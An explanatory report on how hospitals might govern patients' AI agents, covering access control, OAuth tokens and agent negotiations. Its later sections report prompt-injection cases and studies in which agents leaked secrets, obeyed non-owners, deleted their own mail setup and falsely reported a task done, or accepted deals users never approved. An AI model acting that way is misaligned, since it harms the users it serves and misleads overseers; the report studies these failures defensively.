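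The draft covers only platforms with more than 50 million American customers, so no single hospital's portal is likely to qualify. It would also need changes to suit a ward. The duty to avoid harm protects the user. The agent must safeguard any personal data it handles, but the roommate has no say in whether it listens. Someone who runs an agent only for herself also counts as a provider and has to register. The Commission could take 180 days to evaluate her registration, much longer than the pneumonia patient's three-day stay.

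### Do arguments about platforms hold for a hospital?

Pattison and colleagues count on competition to discipline hosts, because users who know which websites block their agents can go elsewhere. A patient who arrives by ambulance can't, and neither can someone whose rare disease only one nearby centre treats, so they can't act on being told that the hospital blocks agents. This weakens the case for letting the hospital decide, but it doesn't show that the patient should decide instead, because the patient's roommate can't go elsewhere either.

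The comparison with a surrogate, which comes from medicine, fits only some patients. A surrogate acts for a patient who can't, but most patients who use an agent could send the message or question the bill themselves. A hospital that blocks the agent makes the task slower and harder for them but doesn't take away their authority. The comparison fits much better when a patient is too confused or exhausted to use the portal, and she may have no relative to act for her.

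Many hospitals already give patients' relatives proxy accounts, which supports the case for letting patients delegate to an agent. A hospital that accepts a daughter as a proxy needs a reason to reject a software agent in the same role. One reason is that staff can phone the daughter to ask what she meant. That justifies putting conditions on the agent but doesn't justify a complete ban.

The comparison with a web browser fails in a shared room. A browser shows the user only what a website's owner chose to send her, but a patient in bed hears much that nobody meant for her. If her agent could do whatever she may do, it could listen to her roommate's diagnosis, because she is allowed to be there and can't help hearing it. Pattison and colleagues avoid this result by accepting other people's privacy as a ground for restriction, but on a ward that exception would apply for much of the day. It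 makes more sense there to presume against recording other people, and to apply the presumption in favour of agents only to the patient's own account.

The test of proportionality also works well for rules about agents. A ban on all agents in a ward to stop them recording roommates would fail the test, because a milder rule would reduce recording just as much. An agent that only reads the patient's blood results, for example, records nobody. A rule against recording while the doctors are at another bed would pass easily, as would a limit on the number of messages an agent may send if nurses are struggling to answer them all.

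Zhang and Xu also expect the standard to vary with the task. They list healthcare management among the activities that need stronger authorisation, logging and monitoring, and they want the user to confirm each medical communication. Requiring confirmation would have stopped the pneumonia patient's assistant from asking about her antibiotics without her approval. It would also make the agent less useful to a patient who is too ill to check what it wrote.

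A hospital may also want to avoid scrutiny. A recording can support a malpractice claim, and an agent that questions every bill will find some that are wrong. The same rule can protect roommates and spare the hospital embarrassment, so you can't tell its purpose from its wording. The hospital's conduct is better evidence. It suggests a wish to avoid scrutiny if the hospital rejects a milder rule that would protect roommates equally well, or forbids patients to record their own consultations while its own scribe listens to the same conversation. Pattison and colleagues would call such a rule a pretext. They had in mind companies protecting their market position, but hiding a hospital's mistakes is a worse motive than protecting a shop's advertising.

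### The case for the hospital

The best argument for host control is that the hospital is the only party with duties to everyone in the room. The patient may be considerate, but she owes her roommate no professional duty of confidentiality. The agent's provider may never learn that the roommate exists. In the example above, the roommate's loss affected the outcome only when the hospital had to answer for it.

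A certificate can't replace that judgement, because it doesn't cover the setting where the agent is used. The same certified agent might be harmless in a private room but harmful in a four-bed bay where a doctor is explaining an HIV test to the man opposite. A nurse on the ward can see who is nearby, which an auditor who tested the agent months earlier couldn't have known. A certificate also stays valid until someone withdraws it, even if an overnight update makes the agent misbehave. The hospital can't wait for an outside body to meet before it stops the agent.

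The hospital also sees effects that no patient can see. One patient's agent sending four messages a day is a small nuisance, but if 200 patients have such agents and each message takes a nurse three minutes, the messages take 40 hours of nursing time a day, and patients without agents wait longer for care. Each patient is acting reasonably, so somebody has to set a limit for all of them, and the hospital is best placed to do it.

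The argument for letting the hospital decide depends only on the hospital knowing more about the ward and having more responsibility for it than anyone else, which is usually true. The hospital doesn't have to be wise or generous. The argument is strongest for decisions about the shared room and the staff's time. It gives the hospital little authority over what a patient does with her own blood results once she has them.

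### The case for the patient

The patient has the strongest reason to check her treatment, because she is the one who suffers if the hospital gives her the wrong drug. *Preventive governance for patient‐centred medical AI* argues that patients' autonomy is a potential safety mechanism as well as an ethical principle. It concerns the AI that hospitals use on patients, and examines whether patients can know about it, contest its role and reach a human when it matters. A patient who doesn't understand her own record can hardly do any of these things, but an agent could help her.

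Her interests also sometimes conflict with the hospital's, as when she disputes a bill or asks why a nurse missed a dose. The hospital shouldn't choose the agent that helps her complain, for the same reason it shouldn't choose her lawyer. Kapoor and colleagues make a similar argument about platforms, and want independent AI models and common technical standards so that people can have agents without competing loyalties.

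Agents would probably most benefit patients who now have nobody to help them. A patient with a retired doctor in the family already has someone to read her notes and ask awkward questions. Campos and colleagues think an agent could serve patients and carers as a navigator and advocate, organising their records and suggesting what to do next. A ban would deny this help to patients who are alone, while patients with a doctor in the family would still have support.

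This argument depends on the agent being loyal and competent, which a sick person is badly placed to judge. A standard would therefore help her, whether or not it also helps the hospital. The argument also applies only to her own affairs. Her right to an advocate in a billing dispute doesn't entitle her to a transcript of her roommate's consultation.

### Dividing the decision

These two cases are mostly about different things, so they conflict less than they seem to. The patient should choose her agent and decide what it does with her own information. When the agent acts in her portal account, the hospital has real risks to control but also a motive to exclude critics, so it should have to admit any agent that meets a published standard. In a shared room, the hospital should decide what the agent may record, within the limits of disability law and proportionality, but it should usually let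 the patient record her own consultation where the law allows it.

That division still leaves the hospital judging its own refusals. Someone has to apply Pattison and colleagues' principles, and Zhang and Xu want refusals to be reviewable, with reasons on record. An outside body could take a week or two to hear appeals about a portal. Most patients on a ward would have gone home by then, so someone on duty who doesn't answer to the ward's managers would have to decide within hours.

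## How can an institution give an agent limited access?

A hospital can give a patient's agent its own credentials, which name both the patient and the agent, cover only a few tasks and expire soon. Patients' apps already read records in roughly this way. Most of the technology for letting an agent do more than read also exists, but nearly all current work on it assumes that the institution chose the agent.

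### Least privilege and the confused deputy

The basic rule is *least privilege*, which means that a program or person should have only the access that the job requires. The computer scientists Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder set it out in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975). An agent that checks blood results has to read them, but it doesn't need to read psychiatric notes or change the patient's address. Limiting its access reduces the damage it can do if it makes a mistake or an attacker takes it over.

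Saltzer and Schroeder added that a system should refuse anything not explicitly allowed and check every request, not only the first. They also wanted protection to be easy to use, so that people would routinely apply it correctly.

Hospitals usually control what staff can do through *role-based* access control, in which each employee gets the permissions attached to a role, such as ward nurse or billing clerk. This is manageable with thousands of staff but too coarse for agents, because a "patient's agent" role would give the same access to an agent that only reads results and one that also requests drugs.

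*Attribute-based* control decides each request from facts about the requester, the data, the action and the circumstances. A rule might let an agent read a blood result if the result belongs to the patient who authorised the agent, the laboratory has released it, and the patient's permission hasn't expired. The NIST concept paper *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026) lists an attribute-based standard among those NIST might use for agents. One advantage of this method is that permissions can change in response to events, such as a patient's discharge. A hospital would probably combine the two methods, using a role to set the most that any patient's agent may do and attributes to narrow it for each patient.

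Neither method prevents the *confused deputy* problem, in which someone tricks a program into using its authority on their behalf. Norm Hardy described an example in *The Confused Deputy* (1988). A company's compiler, a program that translates code, had permission to write in a system directory because it kept usage statistics there. The company's billing records were in the same directory. A user who had no permission to write to the billing file asked the compiler to save some output under that file's name. The compiler did have permission, so it overwrote the billing records.

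Prompt injection turns an agent into a confused deputy. *Agent Authenticator* (Ganesan, 2026) describes a 2025 incident on the code-sharing site GitHub. A coding agent read malicious text that someone had posted in a public project, then fetched its user's private code and published it. The agent's single token covered every project its user could access. On a ward, the malicious text might be in a document that someone uploaded to the patient's record.

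Least privilege would have helped on GitHub, because an agent with access to only one public project can't leak a private one. It helps less when an attack uses only actions the agent is already allowed to take. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026), a guide for companies, recommends testing permissions in combination, because an agent that can both read sensitive data and send messages outside can leak the data. A hospital can't fully do this, because it sees only the permissions it has granted to the agent. If a patient has also connected her agent to her email, the agent can read a test result with the hospital's permission and send it out with hers, without the hospital seeing the email.

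### Why a password fails these tests

An agent with the patient's portal password has all her access, which is nearly always more than its task requires. It usually keeps that access until somebody changes the password, and an attacker who tricks the agent with hidden text can use all of it.

NIST's August 2026 blog post *Back to the Future* describes giving passwords to agents as common and warns that the resulting loss of accountability matters most for payments and health information.

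Software developers often make a similar mistake with static keys, which are long strings that work like passwords and rarely expire. Ganesan cites an analysis of 5,205 open-source connectors that link AI agents to outside tools and data. Of these, 53% relied on static keys or personal access tokens, and only 8.5% used OAuth, the standard behind patients' record apps. Thieves can collect such keys in bulk. In 2025, malicious software took 2,349 credentials from 1,079 developers' computers, partly by using the AI tools on those computers to search for them.

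### Delegated access, step by step

An agent can get access through OAuth, much as a record app does. The provider registers the agent, and the patient signs in on the hospital's own page and approves all or part of the access the agent requests. The copy of the agent on her phone also needs its own identifier and cryptographic key.

Next, the agent needs a token that names both of them. OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange, which the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) published in 2020 as RFC 8693, defines how to produce one. The agent sends the hospital's authorisation server a *subject token*, which shows whose authority it is using, and an *actor token*, which shows who is using it. The server checks both, decides what to allow and issues a new token. In the ward example, the new token might contain these fields:

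| Field | What it means | Example |
|---|---|---|
| sub | Whose authority this is | The patient |
| act | Who is using it | The assistant on her phone |
| aud | Which service should accept it | The laboratory results service |
| scope | What it allows | Reading results from this stay |
| exp | When it stops working | 10:15 today |

RFC 8693 also permits *impersonation*, in which the new token names only the patient, so the service that receives it can't tell the agent from her. A hospital could therefore follow the standard and still get the same useless log that a shared password produces. To prevent this, it has to require a token that names both the patient and the agent.

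The results service checks the token every time the agent makes a request. It confirms that the hospital's server signed the token, that the token is meant for this service and covers this action, and that it hasn't expired. The token wouldn't work at the messaging service, and by 10:16 it would have expired.

An ordinary token works for anyone who holds it, like a cinema ticket. An extension called DPoP also requires the agent to prove, with each request, that it holds a private key, so a thief who copies only the token can't use it. DPoP doesn't help if the attacker controls the agent, because the agent will supply the proof.

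The agent might pass part of the job to a second agent. RFC 8693 lets a token record the whole chain of agents, but services must base their decision on the current agent and treat the earlier ones as information only. A hospital that doesn't want its patients' agents to subcontract has to prevent this when it issues the token, because the results service won't do so later.

The hospital also logs each request. OpenAI recommends recording at least who started the task, which agent acted, what it did and where, who approved it and the outcome, while keeping sensitive content to a minimum. That advice is for companies that run their own agents and can see what an agent read before it acted. A hospital can't see what a patient's agent read, so its log can show that the agent requested a kidney result at 9:12, but not whether the patient or a hidden instruction prompted the request.

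Finally, the hospital can revoke access. It can immediately stop issuing new tokens, but a service that checks only a token's signature and expiry will keep accepting an old one until it expires. An agent that makes a request every two seconds could make 1,800 requests with an hour-long token and 150 with a five-minute one. The hospital could instead have each service check with the central server that a token is still valid. Revocation would then work almost immediately, but agents would lose access to every service if the central server failed.

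South, Marro and colleagues (2025), in *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents*, propose building on this with three linked credentials. One identifies the user, one identifies and describes the agent, and one records what the user has delegated. They also suggest translating instructions in ordinary language into permissions that a computer can enforce. For example, "Help me with my medicines" might become permission to read the medicines list and request refills of two named drugs. The patient can check these permissions before approving them, and the hospital's server enforces them regardless of how the agent interprets the instruction.

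### Published standards, drafts and NIST's project

OAuth is used almost everywhere, including in the FHIR connections that patients' apps use. Token exchange, DPoP and Rich Authorization Requests are published standards, and the last of these allows a permission as precise as "one refill of this drug". But a hospital can't use them until its record system supports them.

Newer work mostly serves companies and their own staff. The Identity Assertion JWT Authorization Grant lets a company's sign-in service arrange for one application to use another. Ganesan reports that corporate sign-in services have adopted it for agents, though NIST still calls it an emerging standard. It works well when one employer manages sign-in for all the applications involved, which isn't true of a hospital portal and an app the patient chose. Transaction Tokens, another specification in development, are meant to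 help narrow permissions as one agent hands work to the next.

*AI Agent Authentication and Authorization*, which OpenAI's guide cites, is an individual Internet-Draft, not a standard. It was submitted for discussion, and the IETF hasn't endorsed it. The most relevant effort for patients may be at FIDO, the industry group behind passkeys, which is looking at ways to give an agent its own sign-in device or key tied to a user's identity. NIST says that work is in its early phases.

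NIST's own project is also at an early stage. Booth and colleagues published their concept paper in February 2026 to ask whether NIST should build a demonstration of agent identity with commercial products. It drew more than 600 formal responses, according to Galluzzo (2026), in *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*, the notice for a conference talk that November. Booth's *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (2026) followed in October as the second post in NIST's series on the subject. The project's web page, NCCoE's *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, was still soliciting comments in November, and NIST had yet to develop a project description. (SI stands for "super intelligence", which the page uses where the concept paper said AI.)

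When the project starts, it won't cover visitors' agents. Booth and colleagues plan to focus first on companies' own agents, where there is more control and visibility, and to exclude "external agents from untrusted sources". To a hospital, a patient's assistant is such an agent. They say that later rounds could cover individuals' agents.

In September, NIST (2026) finalised guidelines on protecting identity and access tokens from misuse. *NIST and CISA finalize token security guidance for federal cloud systems* (Jadhav, 2026) describes them as recommendations for government agencies and cloud providers on issuing, verifying and revoking tokens. Hospitals' suppliers could adopt much the same practices without waiting for a standard on agents.

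### How a member can vouch for a guest

Some visitors don't have accounts. A patient's daughter might want her phone, and the agent on it, to use the guest network or a printer. Most institutions either give every guest the same password, so they can't tell guests apart, or make each guest register, which takes time and reveals who is visiting.

Avizheh, Safavi-Naini and Sun (2026), in *Sponsored Group Signature and its Application to Privacy-preserving Guest Access*, propose that a registered member vouch for the guest. Their method builds on *group signatures*, invented in 1991, which let anyone check that some member of a group signed a message but let only the group's manager find out which member.

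The building's management first enrols sponsors, such as residents or employees, and gives each one a signing key and a pseudonym. Guests don't have to register with the building. When a guest arrives, her phone creates a private key that it never shares and a matching public key. To issue her a token, the sponsor signs the public key together with conditions such as an expiry time, and adds the encrypted pseudonym. The guest's phone then uses its private key to prove that the token belongs to it. The access system checks the signature, decrypts the pseudonym to count how many tokens that sponsor has issued, and refuses access if the sponsor is over the limit.

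The access system can confirm that a genuine member vouched for this guest, but it does not receive either person's name or a record of who invited whom. It can link requests from the same guest to detect misuse, such as of a printer. It can also link guests who have the same sponsor, which it must do to enforce the limit.

If a guest misbehaves, the manager can open the signature to identify the sponsor. Only the sponsor knows who the guest is, so the manager then has to ask the sponsor for help. The scheme is meant to reveal sponsors only after misbehaviour, but the manager is technically able to open a signature at any time, so a building would need its own rules for when this is allowed.

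Pseudonyms also give less privacy in a small building. The manager releases them to the access system in batches, so that the system can't match a new pseudonym to a new member. With a batch of 20, a guess at which pseudonym belongs to a member is right one time in 20. A clinic that enrols two sponsors in a month must either make them wait for a larger batch or give them very little privacy.

The cryptography is fast enough. In tests with 100 sponsors, issuing and checking a guest's token took about 30 milliseconds of computing in total, versus about 5 without the privacy features, and the guest's phone did almost none of the extra work. But Avizheh and colleagues built only the cryptographic parts, as a proof of concept, and left an efficient way to revoke members for future work. An institution that used the scheme now would have to rely mainly on short expiry times.

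Avizheh and colleagues list hospitals among the places where it could help, and it could spare a visitor from revealing which patient on a psychiatric ward she has come to see. It isn't suitable for medical records, because a doctor who gets a message about a blood thinner has to know which patient it concerns. Accountability is also harder in a hospital. An employer can discipline an employee who vouched for a troublesome guest, but a hospital can do little to a patient beyond refusing to let her sponsor anyone else.

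### Permissions for three days on a ward

The pneumonia patient's assistant could get by with four narrow permissions. The limits below are illustrations, since no standard sets them.

| Task | Scope | Expiry | Human approval | Log entry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading results | Her own released results from this stay | Ten-minute tokens, renewable until a week after discharge | The patient approves once, when she connects the agent | Patient, agent, each result opened, time |
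| Messaging staff | Text to her ward team, up to four messages a day | Ends at discharge | The patient approves the exact text of each message | Patient, agent, approved text, time of approval, recipient |
| Requesting a refill | One drug already on her list, at the same dose | Single use, within 24 hours | The patient approves the request, and a clinician or pharmacist decides on it | Drug, dose, agent, both decisions |
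| Joining the guest network | Internet only, with no route to clinical systems or other guests' devices | 24 hours, renewable until discharge | The patient or a member of staff vouches for the device | Device, sponsor, start and end times, but not the sites visited |

On the second day, the assistant reads the kidney result without asking her again. It then drafts a question about her antibiotic dose. The hospital's own page shows her the text and requests her approval to send it, because an assistant that showed the text itself could display one message and send another. Ganesan proposes a stricter version, not yet fully built, in which the patient's phone signs the exact action with a passkey so that nobody can reuse her approval for anything else.

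The nurse sees that the assistant drafted the message and the patient approved it. If the message contains a mistake, the nurse can ask the patient about it.

Asking the patient to approve more actions wouldn't necessarily make her safer. If the assistant reads 40 items a day and sends four messages, approving everything means 44 prompts, and she will soon tap "allow" without looking. NIST compares this to attackers who flood people with sign-in requests until someone accepts one by mistake. She could reasonably give the assistant a single approval to read her own results, so that she can focus on the four messages.

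Even four may be too many while she has a high fever. A relative with a proxy account could approve messages for her, or the hospital could offer a few fixed requests, such as "please explain this result to me", that need no approval because they can do little harm. Fixed requests would also be quicker for the nurse to answer.

Many hospitals already offer read-only app access and guest Wi-Fi, so half of this table would require little change. Accepting messages and refill requests from an approved agent would be new for most of them, and they would depend on the maker of their record system to build this feature.

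### What happens at discharge

When the patient goes home, the hospital's admissions system can signal its access system to end the permission to message the ward and remove her phone from the guest network. The hospital should also deal with anything unfinished. If she approves a draft message an hour after leaving, it could reach a nurse who is no longer looking after her, so the system should cancel it or send it to the clinic responsible for her follow-up.

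Permission to read results should last a week longer. Some tests, such as blood cultures, can take several days, and the results may matter more once a doctor no longer visits her each morning. She also keeps the right to her own record after she leaves the hospital. When the week ends, she can approve a new permission for her outpatient care if she still wants the assistant's help.

The permissions in the table don't cover charges, so when the bill arrives on the third day, she would also have to give the assistant separate access to billing. This is a small nuisance, but it gives her a chance to decide whether "sort this out" means asking a question or disputing the charge.

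### What happens after a compromise

Suppose hidden text in an uploaded document takes over the assistant. It can't open the patient's psychiatric notes or message a nurse without the patient's approval. But it can read every result from her current stay and send them to a stranger through her email account.

At 2:20 the hospital's security team notices that the assistant has opened every result within a minute. The team refuses to renew the assistant's tokens, revokes the current one, and cancels any pending refill request. It uses the log to see which results the assistant opened. The patient's own sign-in still works, so she can see her results and write to the ward herself.

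OpenAI's guide warns that stopping an agent and revoking its access are separate steps. A token may still work after the agent stops, and an agent that loses a token may carry on with other work. A company can take both steps with an agent it runs. The hospital can only revoke the assistant's access to its own systems. The assistant may still be reading the patient's email after that, and the hospital has to ask her or the assistant's provider to stop it.

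Giving an agent its own identity is most useful when the same fault affects many patients. If 200 patients use the same assistant and its latest update is faulty, the hospital can suspend that assistant for all of them at once without locking anyone's account. If the patients had instead shared their passwords with the assistant, the hospital would have to work out who was affected, and it would probably miss some.

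### What a token can't do

A token limits the assistant's access to the hospital's computer systems but doesn't control its microphone. The assistant could lose every permission in the table and still record the patient in the next bed. To limit recording, the hospital needs rules for the room, such as a roommate's veto on constant listening.

Revoking access also can't recall results that the assistant has already copied to its provider's servers. This is often harmless, but it makes what the hospital releases more important than how quickly it can revoke access. That is a reason to grant access to one stay's results instead of ten years of notes.

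A hospital gets more protection from limiting what any agent can do than from trying to identify the good ones, because knowing an agent's identity doesn't show that it will behave well. Ramil, Al Kafi and colleagues (2026) point out in *Who is the 'I' in AI?* that someone could register an agent with a valid identity, build up a good reputation and then secretly replace its AI model. They propose checking an agent's behaviour over time against a record of how it normally acts. That might catch a swapped model, but a provider's ordinary update could look much the same, and a patient's three-day stay is too short to establish what is normal for her assistant.

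Some hosts won't be able to do any of this themselves. PYMNTS's *US Intelligence Chief Calls for Digital IDs for AI Agents* (2026) reports that Doug Cossa, a senior US intelligence official, said in August 2026 that the federal government had no unified system across its agencies for establishing the identity of AI agents. A two-doctor clinic is unlikely to do better on its own. It can ask its record-system supplier for these controls. Until it gets them, it can let the patient download her results for her agent to read, which gives the agent no access to the clinic's systems. A hotel or a law office may need only a separate guest network and a person who answers messages.

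Patients also have to prefer using the token to sharing their password. NIST expects people to keep sharing passwords unless the secure method is also easy, and Saltzer and Schroeder made a similar point in 1975. If connecting an approved assistant takes three forms and a call to the help desk, a sick patient will give the assistant her password instead, and the hospital's log will again show only her name.

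## What can go wrong when the agent deals with staff and with the institution's own AI?

Even with its own credentials and a short list of permissions, an agent on a ward has to deal with others, usually a nurse or doctor but possibly the hospital's own billing or scheduling agent. Hardly any research covers patients' agents in either situation. The evidence on dealings with staff comes from patients who bring chatbot answers to appointments, and most of the evidence on dealings between agents comes from simulations.

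### How staff respond to AI that patients bring

Most doctors seem to react well when patients bring up information from AI. *Public Perceptions of AI in Medicine and Implications for Future Medical Education* covers 524 patients who raised AI information about their symptoms with a doctor. Of these, 58.2% described the doctor as collaborative, 24.4% as neutral, 5.7% as dismissive and 2.7% as defensive. Patients who expect a bad reaction may not mention the chatbot, so these figures probably make doctors look slightly more receptive than they are.

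Doctors report that consultations take longer when patients have used AI for health information. Almalki and AlMubarak (2026), in *Navigating the artificial intelligence-informed patient*, surveyed 393 physicians in Saudi Arabia, of whom 262 had met such a patient in the previous six months. Of those 262, 79.4% said they spent more time on these consultations and 65.7% found decisions harder. Only about 20% of all the physicians considered the information reliable, yet three-quarters of those who had met such patients discussed it with them. Physicians under 30 were much more favourable than those aged 50 or over, so how a patient is received may depend on which doctor is on duty.

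The survey spread through social media and physicians' own contacts, so it may not represent Saudi doctors generally. It also didn't measure how many extra minutes the consultations took. If five of a doctor's 20 daily patients bring AI output and each adds three minutes, the doctor loses 15 minutes a day, which is about one appointment. Messages could take more time because they arrive outside any appointment, but neither survey counted them. An agent might reduce the number of messages, though, by answering simple questions itself.

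The surveys also don't show who was right when the AI and the doctor disagreed. A decision can become harder because the doctor has to correct a chatbot's mistake, or because the chatbot raised a possibility the doctor had missed. A hospital that counts all the extra time as a burden will overlook the second kind of case.

Some US health systems now coach clinicians on what to say to patients who use AI. Becker's Hospital Review's *Patient-generated AI* describes a short standard message at Virginia Hospital Center that AI can help patients prepare questions but is not a diagnosis. That is true, but it doesn't answer a patient who has correctly noticed an abnormal kidney result. Jason La Marca of Mission Community Hospital in Los Angeles compares AI output to the web printouts patients have long brought in. The comparison works for a chatbot's answer, but an agent can read the doctor's reply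 and send a follow-up question within a minute. Staff need to know when to stop answering the agent and talk to the patient, for example before changing a drug.

### Discussing a tool without vouching for it

Clinicians may worry that asking about a patient's AI makes them responsible for it. Brenner, Gutwald and colleagues (2026), in *Navigating AI in Mental Health Care and Psychotherapy*, advise psychotherapists that discussing a tool the patient chose doesn't make them answerable for it or imply that they endorse it. Refusing to discuss the tool doesn't stop the patient from using it, and the therapist may miss its effect on the treatment.

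Brenner and colleagues' advice to therapists depends on who selected the AI tool. If the therapist did, she should check its evidence and privacy terms, and she remains professionally responsible for using it. If the patient did, the therapist can discuss its known limits without suggesting that she has audited it. She should ask about it neutrally, make clear that answering is voluntary, and not demand to see the patient's private conversations. They call these steps GUIDE, which stands for gather, understand, inform, document and evaluate.

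GUIDE is an untested proposal, and a court might disagree with it. Still, the distinction is sensible and would work on a ward. A nurse can ask what the pneumonia patient's assistant is for and point out a wrong dose. But if she copies an allergy from its message into the chart without checking, she has relied on the assistant, and the patient having chosen it is a poor excuse for that.

### When another agent answers

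A hospital's billing chatbot may be answering a patient's AI agent rather than the patient. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) warn in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* that an organisation can't assume it is dealing with a person once a customer uses an agent, because the system then includes an agent that the organisation doesn't control. Pine AI, for example, already negotiates bills and pursues complaints by phone for its users (*Whose Side Is Your Agent On?*, 2026).

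According to the same paper, a basic difficulty is that developers have mostly built and tested agents to help whoever is talking to them. An agent disputing a bill talks to the hospital but has to protect the patient, so helping the hospital can work against the patient.

*Faithful Delegates?* (Liu, 2026) tests how well language models represent a user in 1,764 negotiations across 18 areas, including hospital billing. In each, a simulated user gives the agent a limit, which is the worst deal she would accept, and may mark some offers and documents as needing her approval. The opponent follows the same fixed rules for every model and exploits any weakness the agent reveals. To succeed, the agent has to reach the right outcome without breaking its limit, exceeding its authority or disclosing a secret.

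Among 17 models, the success rate ranged from 6% to 75%, while a simple rule-based program reached 92%. Of the agreements the models reached, 48% involved at least one breach, so a settled bill doesn't prove that a patient's agent served her well. The models were downloadable ones with reasoning switched off or set low, so the best commercial agents would probably do better.

*Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) describes a more realistic experiment. Twenty AI researchers spent two weeks testing and trying to break OpenClaw agents that had their own email accounts, file storage and chat channels. The study shows that certain failures happen, but not how often they happen.

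### Leaking the user's secrets

Shapira and colleagues planted a Social Security number, bank details and medical information in an agent owner's ordinary emails. The agent refused when someone else asked for the Social Security number, but when he asked for the whole email, it sent everything. A patient's agent could similarly refuse to tell a billing agent her income and then attach a bank statement that shows it.

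In Liu's test, the models told the opponent their user's limit in 2% to 80% of negotiations. Suppose a patient would pay at most $400 to settle a bill and the hospital would accept $150. Liu's rule-based program captured 70% of the available gain on average, which here would mean paying $225. After Liu added one sentence revealing the limit, the gain fell to zero, so the patient would pay the full $400. Liu's opponent exploits a revealed limit more than most current AI negotiators, which often fail to use the information they get. The safest precaution is for the patient to keep the limit from her agent and judge each offer herself, though that is more work for her.

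Leaks are harder to prevent when the request sounds reasonable. *ConVerse* (Gomaa, Salem and Abdelnabi, 2025) had assistants plan travel, house purchases and insurance with outside agents that asked for more information than they needed. Across seven models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, attempts to extract private information succeeded in 37% to 88% of cases, and more capable models leaked more. Newer models have since replaced these, but the problem is harder in hospitals because so much medical information is relevant. A scheduling agent booking an MRI scan has good reason to ask about a pacemaker but not about past depression.

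### Obeying someone who is not the user

One of Shapira's agents gave a list of 124 emails to a researcher who was not its owner, then gave him the full text of nine that had nothing to do with him. He persuaded it mainly by blaming it for a mistake and claiming to be in a hurry. The agents did refuse some improper requests, such as one to help fake an email's sender.

Another non-owner asked an agent to delete an email containing a secret. The agent had no tool for deleting emails, so with the non-owner's approval it deleted its own email setup and lost access to its mail. It reported that the secret was gone, but its owner could still see the email in the online mailbox. A false report like this could cost a patient money. If her assistant wrongly tells her that it has disputed a bill, she may miss the deadline for doing so.

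Prompt injection gives outsiders a way to do this on purpose. In Liu's study, when the opponent hid instructions in its messages, the models followed them in 5% to 57% of cases, depending on the model. The share of negotiations with a breach was 16 percentage points higher than with a cooperative opponent. Outside the laboratory, an assessment cited by Reid and colleagues counted 506 injection attempts in 72 hours on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, though it's unclear how many succeeded.

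A hospital's billing agent is unlikely to attack patients deliberately, but it could pass on malicious text from elsewhere. A patient's agent could do the same to the hospital by attaching a document that contains such text to a dispute. Reid and colleagues describe a defence in which a separate agent, with no power to act, rewrites outside text before the main agent reads it. This should remove many hidden instructions, but the rewriting could also garble a drug name.

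### Agreeing to something the user did not approve

In 2% to 23% of Liu's negotiations, the agent either accepted an offer that needed approval or shared a protected document without asking. When the user tightened her limit partway through, 13% of the agreements reached afterwards met the old limit but not the new one. For example, a patient might tell her agent that she can afford $100 a month, then lower the figure to $60 when she learns that her sick pay is ending, and the agent might still agree to $100.

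The other side may also talk an agent into acting against its user's interests. In *ConVerse*, outside agents tried to persuade assistants to buy unnecessary extras, send harmful emails or cancel existing plans, including medical appointments. These attempts succeeded in 2% to 60% of cases, depending on the model.

Unapproved agreements are the easiest of these failures to prevent, because ordinary software can check for approval before anything becomes binding. When Liu tested this on one model, it prevented nearly all unauthorised agreements but didn't stop leaks, because the check doesn't read messages. Telling the model to be loyal worked less well. A checklist of duties made no significant difference to its success rate, and instructions from *Whose Side Is Your Agent On?* reduced breaches but cut the share of negotiations ending in agreement from 59% to 26%. An agent that refuses nearly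 everything can't help a user who needs an agreement, for example to get a bill corrected.

### Losing to a stronger agent

In December 2025 the AI company Anthropic let its Claude models buy and sell goods for 69 of its employees. The Decoder's *Anthropic says stronger AI models cut better deals* describes how Claude asked each person what they wanted to sell and at what price, then negotiated for a week with a budget of $100 per person. Stronger models got better prices, and the people with weaker ones didn't notice they were losing out. These were colleagues trading for small sums, but *The Automated but Risky Game* (2025), which simulated consumer markets, also found that users of less capable agents lost significant amounts to stronger agents.

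Better agents can also help both sides. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026) reports supply-chain negotiations in which the most capable models achieved 98.9% of the possible joint value, compared with 91.0% for the least capable. These figures measure the total value, not how the parties divided it. A patient and a hospital might both gain from a payment plan that weaker agents would miss, even if the hospital's agent secured most of the benefit.

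An agent can also lose by giving up. In Liu's test, institutions sometimes falsely claimed that an offer was final. The models appealed to someone more senior in only 56% of these cases, although they could have done so every time. A hospital could remove this disadvantage by making its agent state how to appeal whenever it refuses a request.

### The August 2026 framework and a disputed bill

Reid and colleagues' framework, written for Australia's industry department, sorts systems of agents by how much governance they share. In the simplest case, one organisation runs every agent. In the next, several parties follow common rules. In an open environment, nobody sets rules for everyone, and an agent may have no reliable information about the agent it is dealing with.

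A customer's own agent can fall into either of the last two groups. If a patient has signed in to the hospital's portal and agreed to its terms, her agent works under common rules. If her agent phones the public billing line without identifying her, the hospital should treat it as a stranger. Reid and colleagues recommend that an organisation dealing with strangers either restrict its own agent to narrow tasks or rely on voluntary standards for identity and reputation, which are still immature.

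Where parties do share rules, controls operate at three levels: each organisation's management of its own agents, the agreement between the parties, and the technical system that connects them. Some controls prevent failures, and others help people recover from them. The table applies these controls to the pneumonia patient's dispute over the scan missing from her records, using specific limits as examples.

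| Level | Prevention | Recovery |
|---|---|---|
| The hospital's billing agent | It can open only this bill, and a clerk must approve large changes | A clerk can stop the negotiation and take over |
| The agreement with the patient | It defines words such as "settle" and "on hold", and no offer binds her until she confirms it | She can cancel within 14 days, and a named person hears disputes |
| The technical system | A form separates the charge, the reason for disputing it and the request | Payment waits until the 14 days are over, and both sides keep records |

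Suppose the hospital's agent offers 30% off a scan the patient never had. The patient owes nothing, but an assistant that treats any agreement as success might accept. The form prevents this mistake by making the assistant choose between "I didn't have this scan" and "I can't afford this scan". The first answer goes to a clerk, who checks whether the scan happened, and only the second leads to a negotiation.

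The definitions matter too, because two agents can use the same word differently without either side noticing, as Reid and colleagues warn. The hospital might call a bill "on hold" when it is waiting for a clerk, while the assistant takes the phrase to mean that debt collection has stopped. If a misunderstanding still occurs, the cancellation period gives the patient time to read the terms and change her mind.

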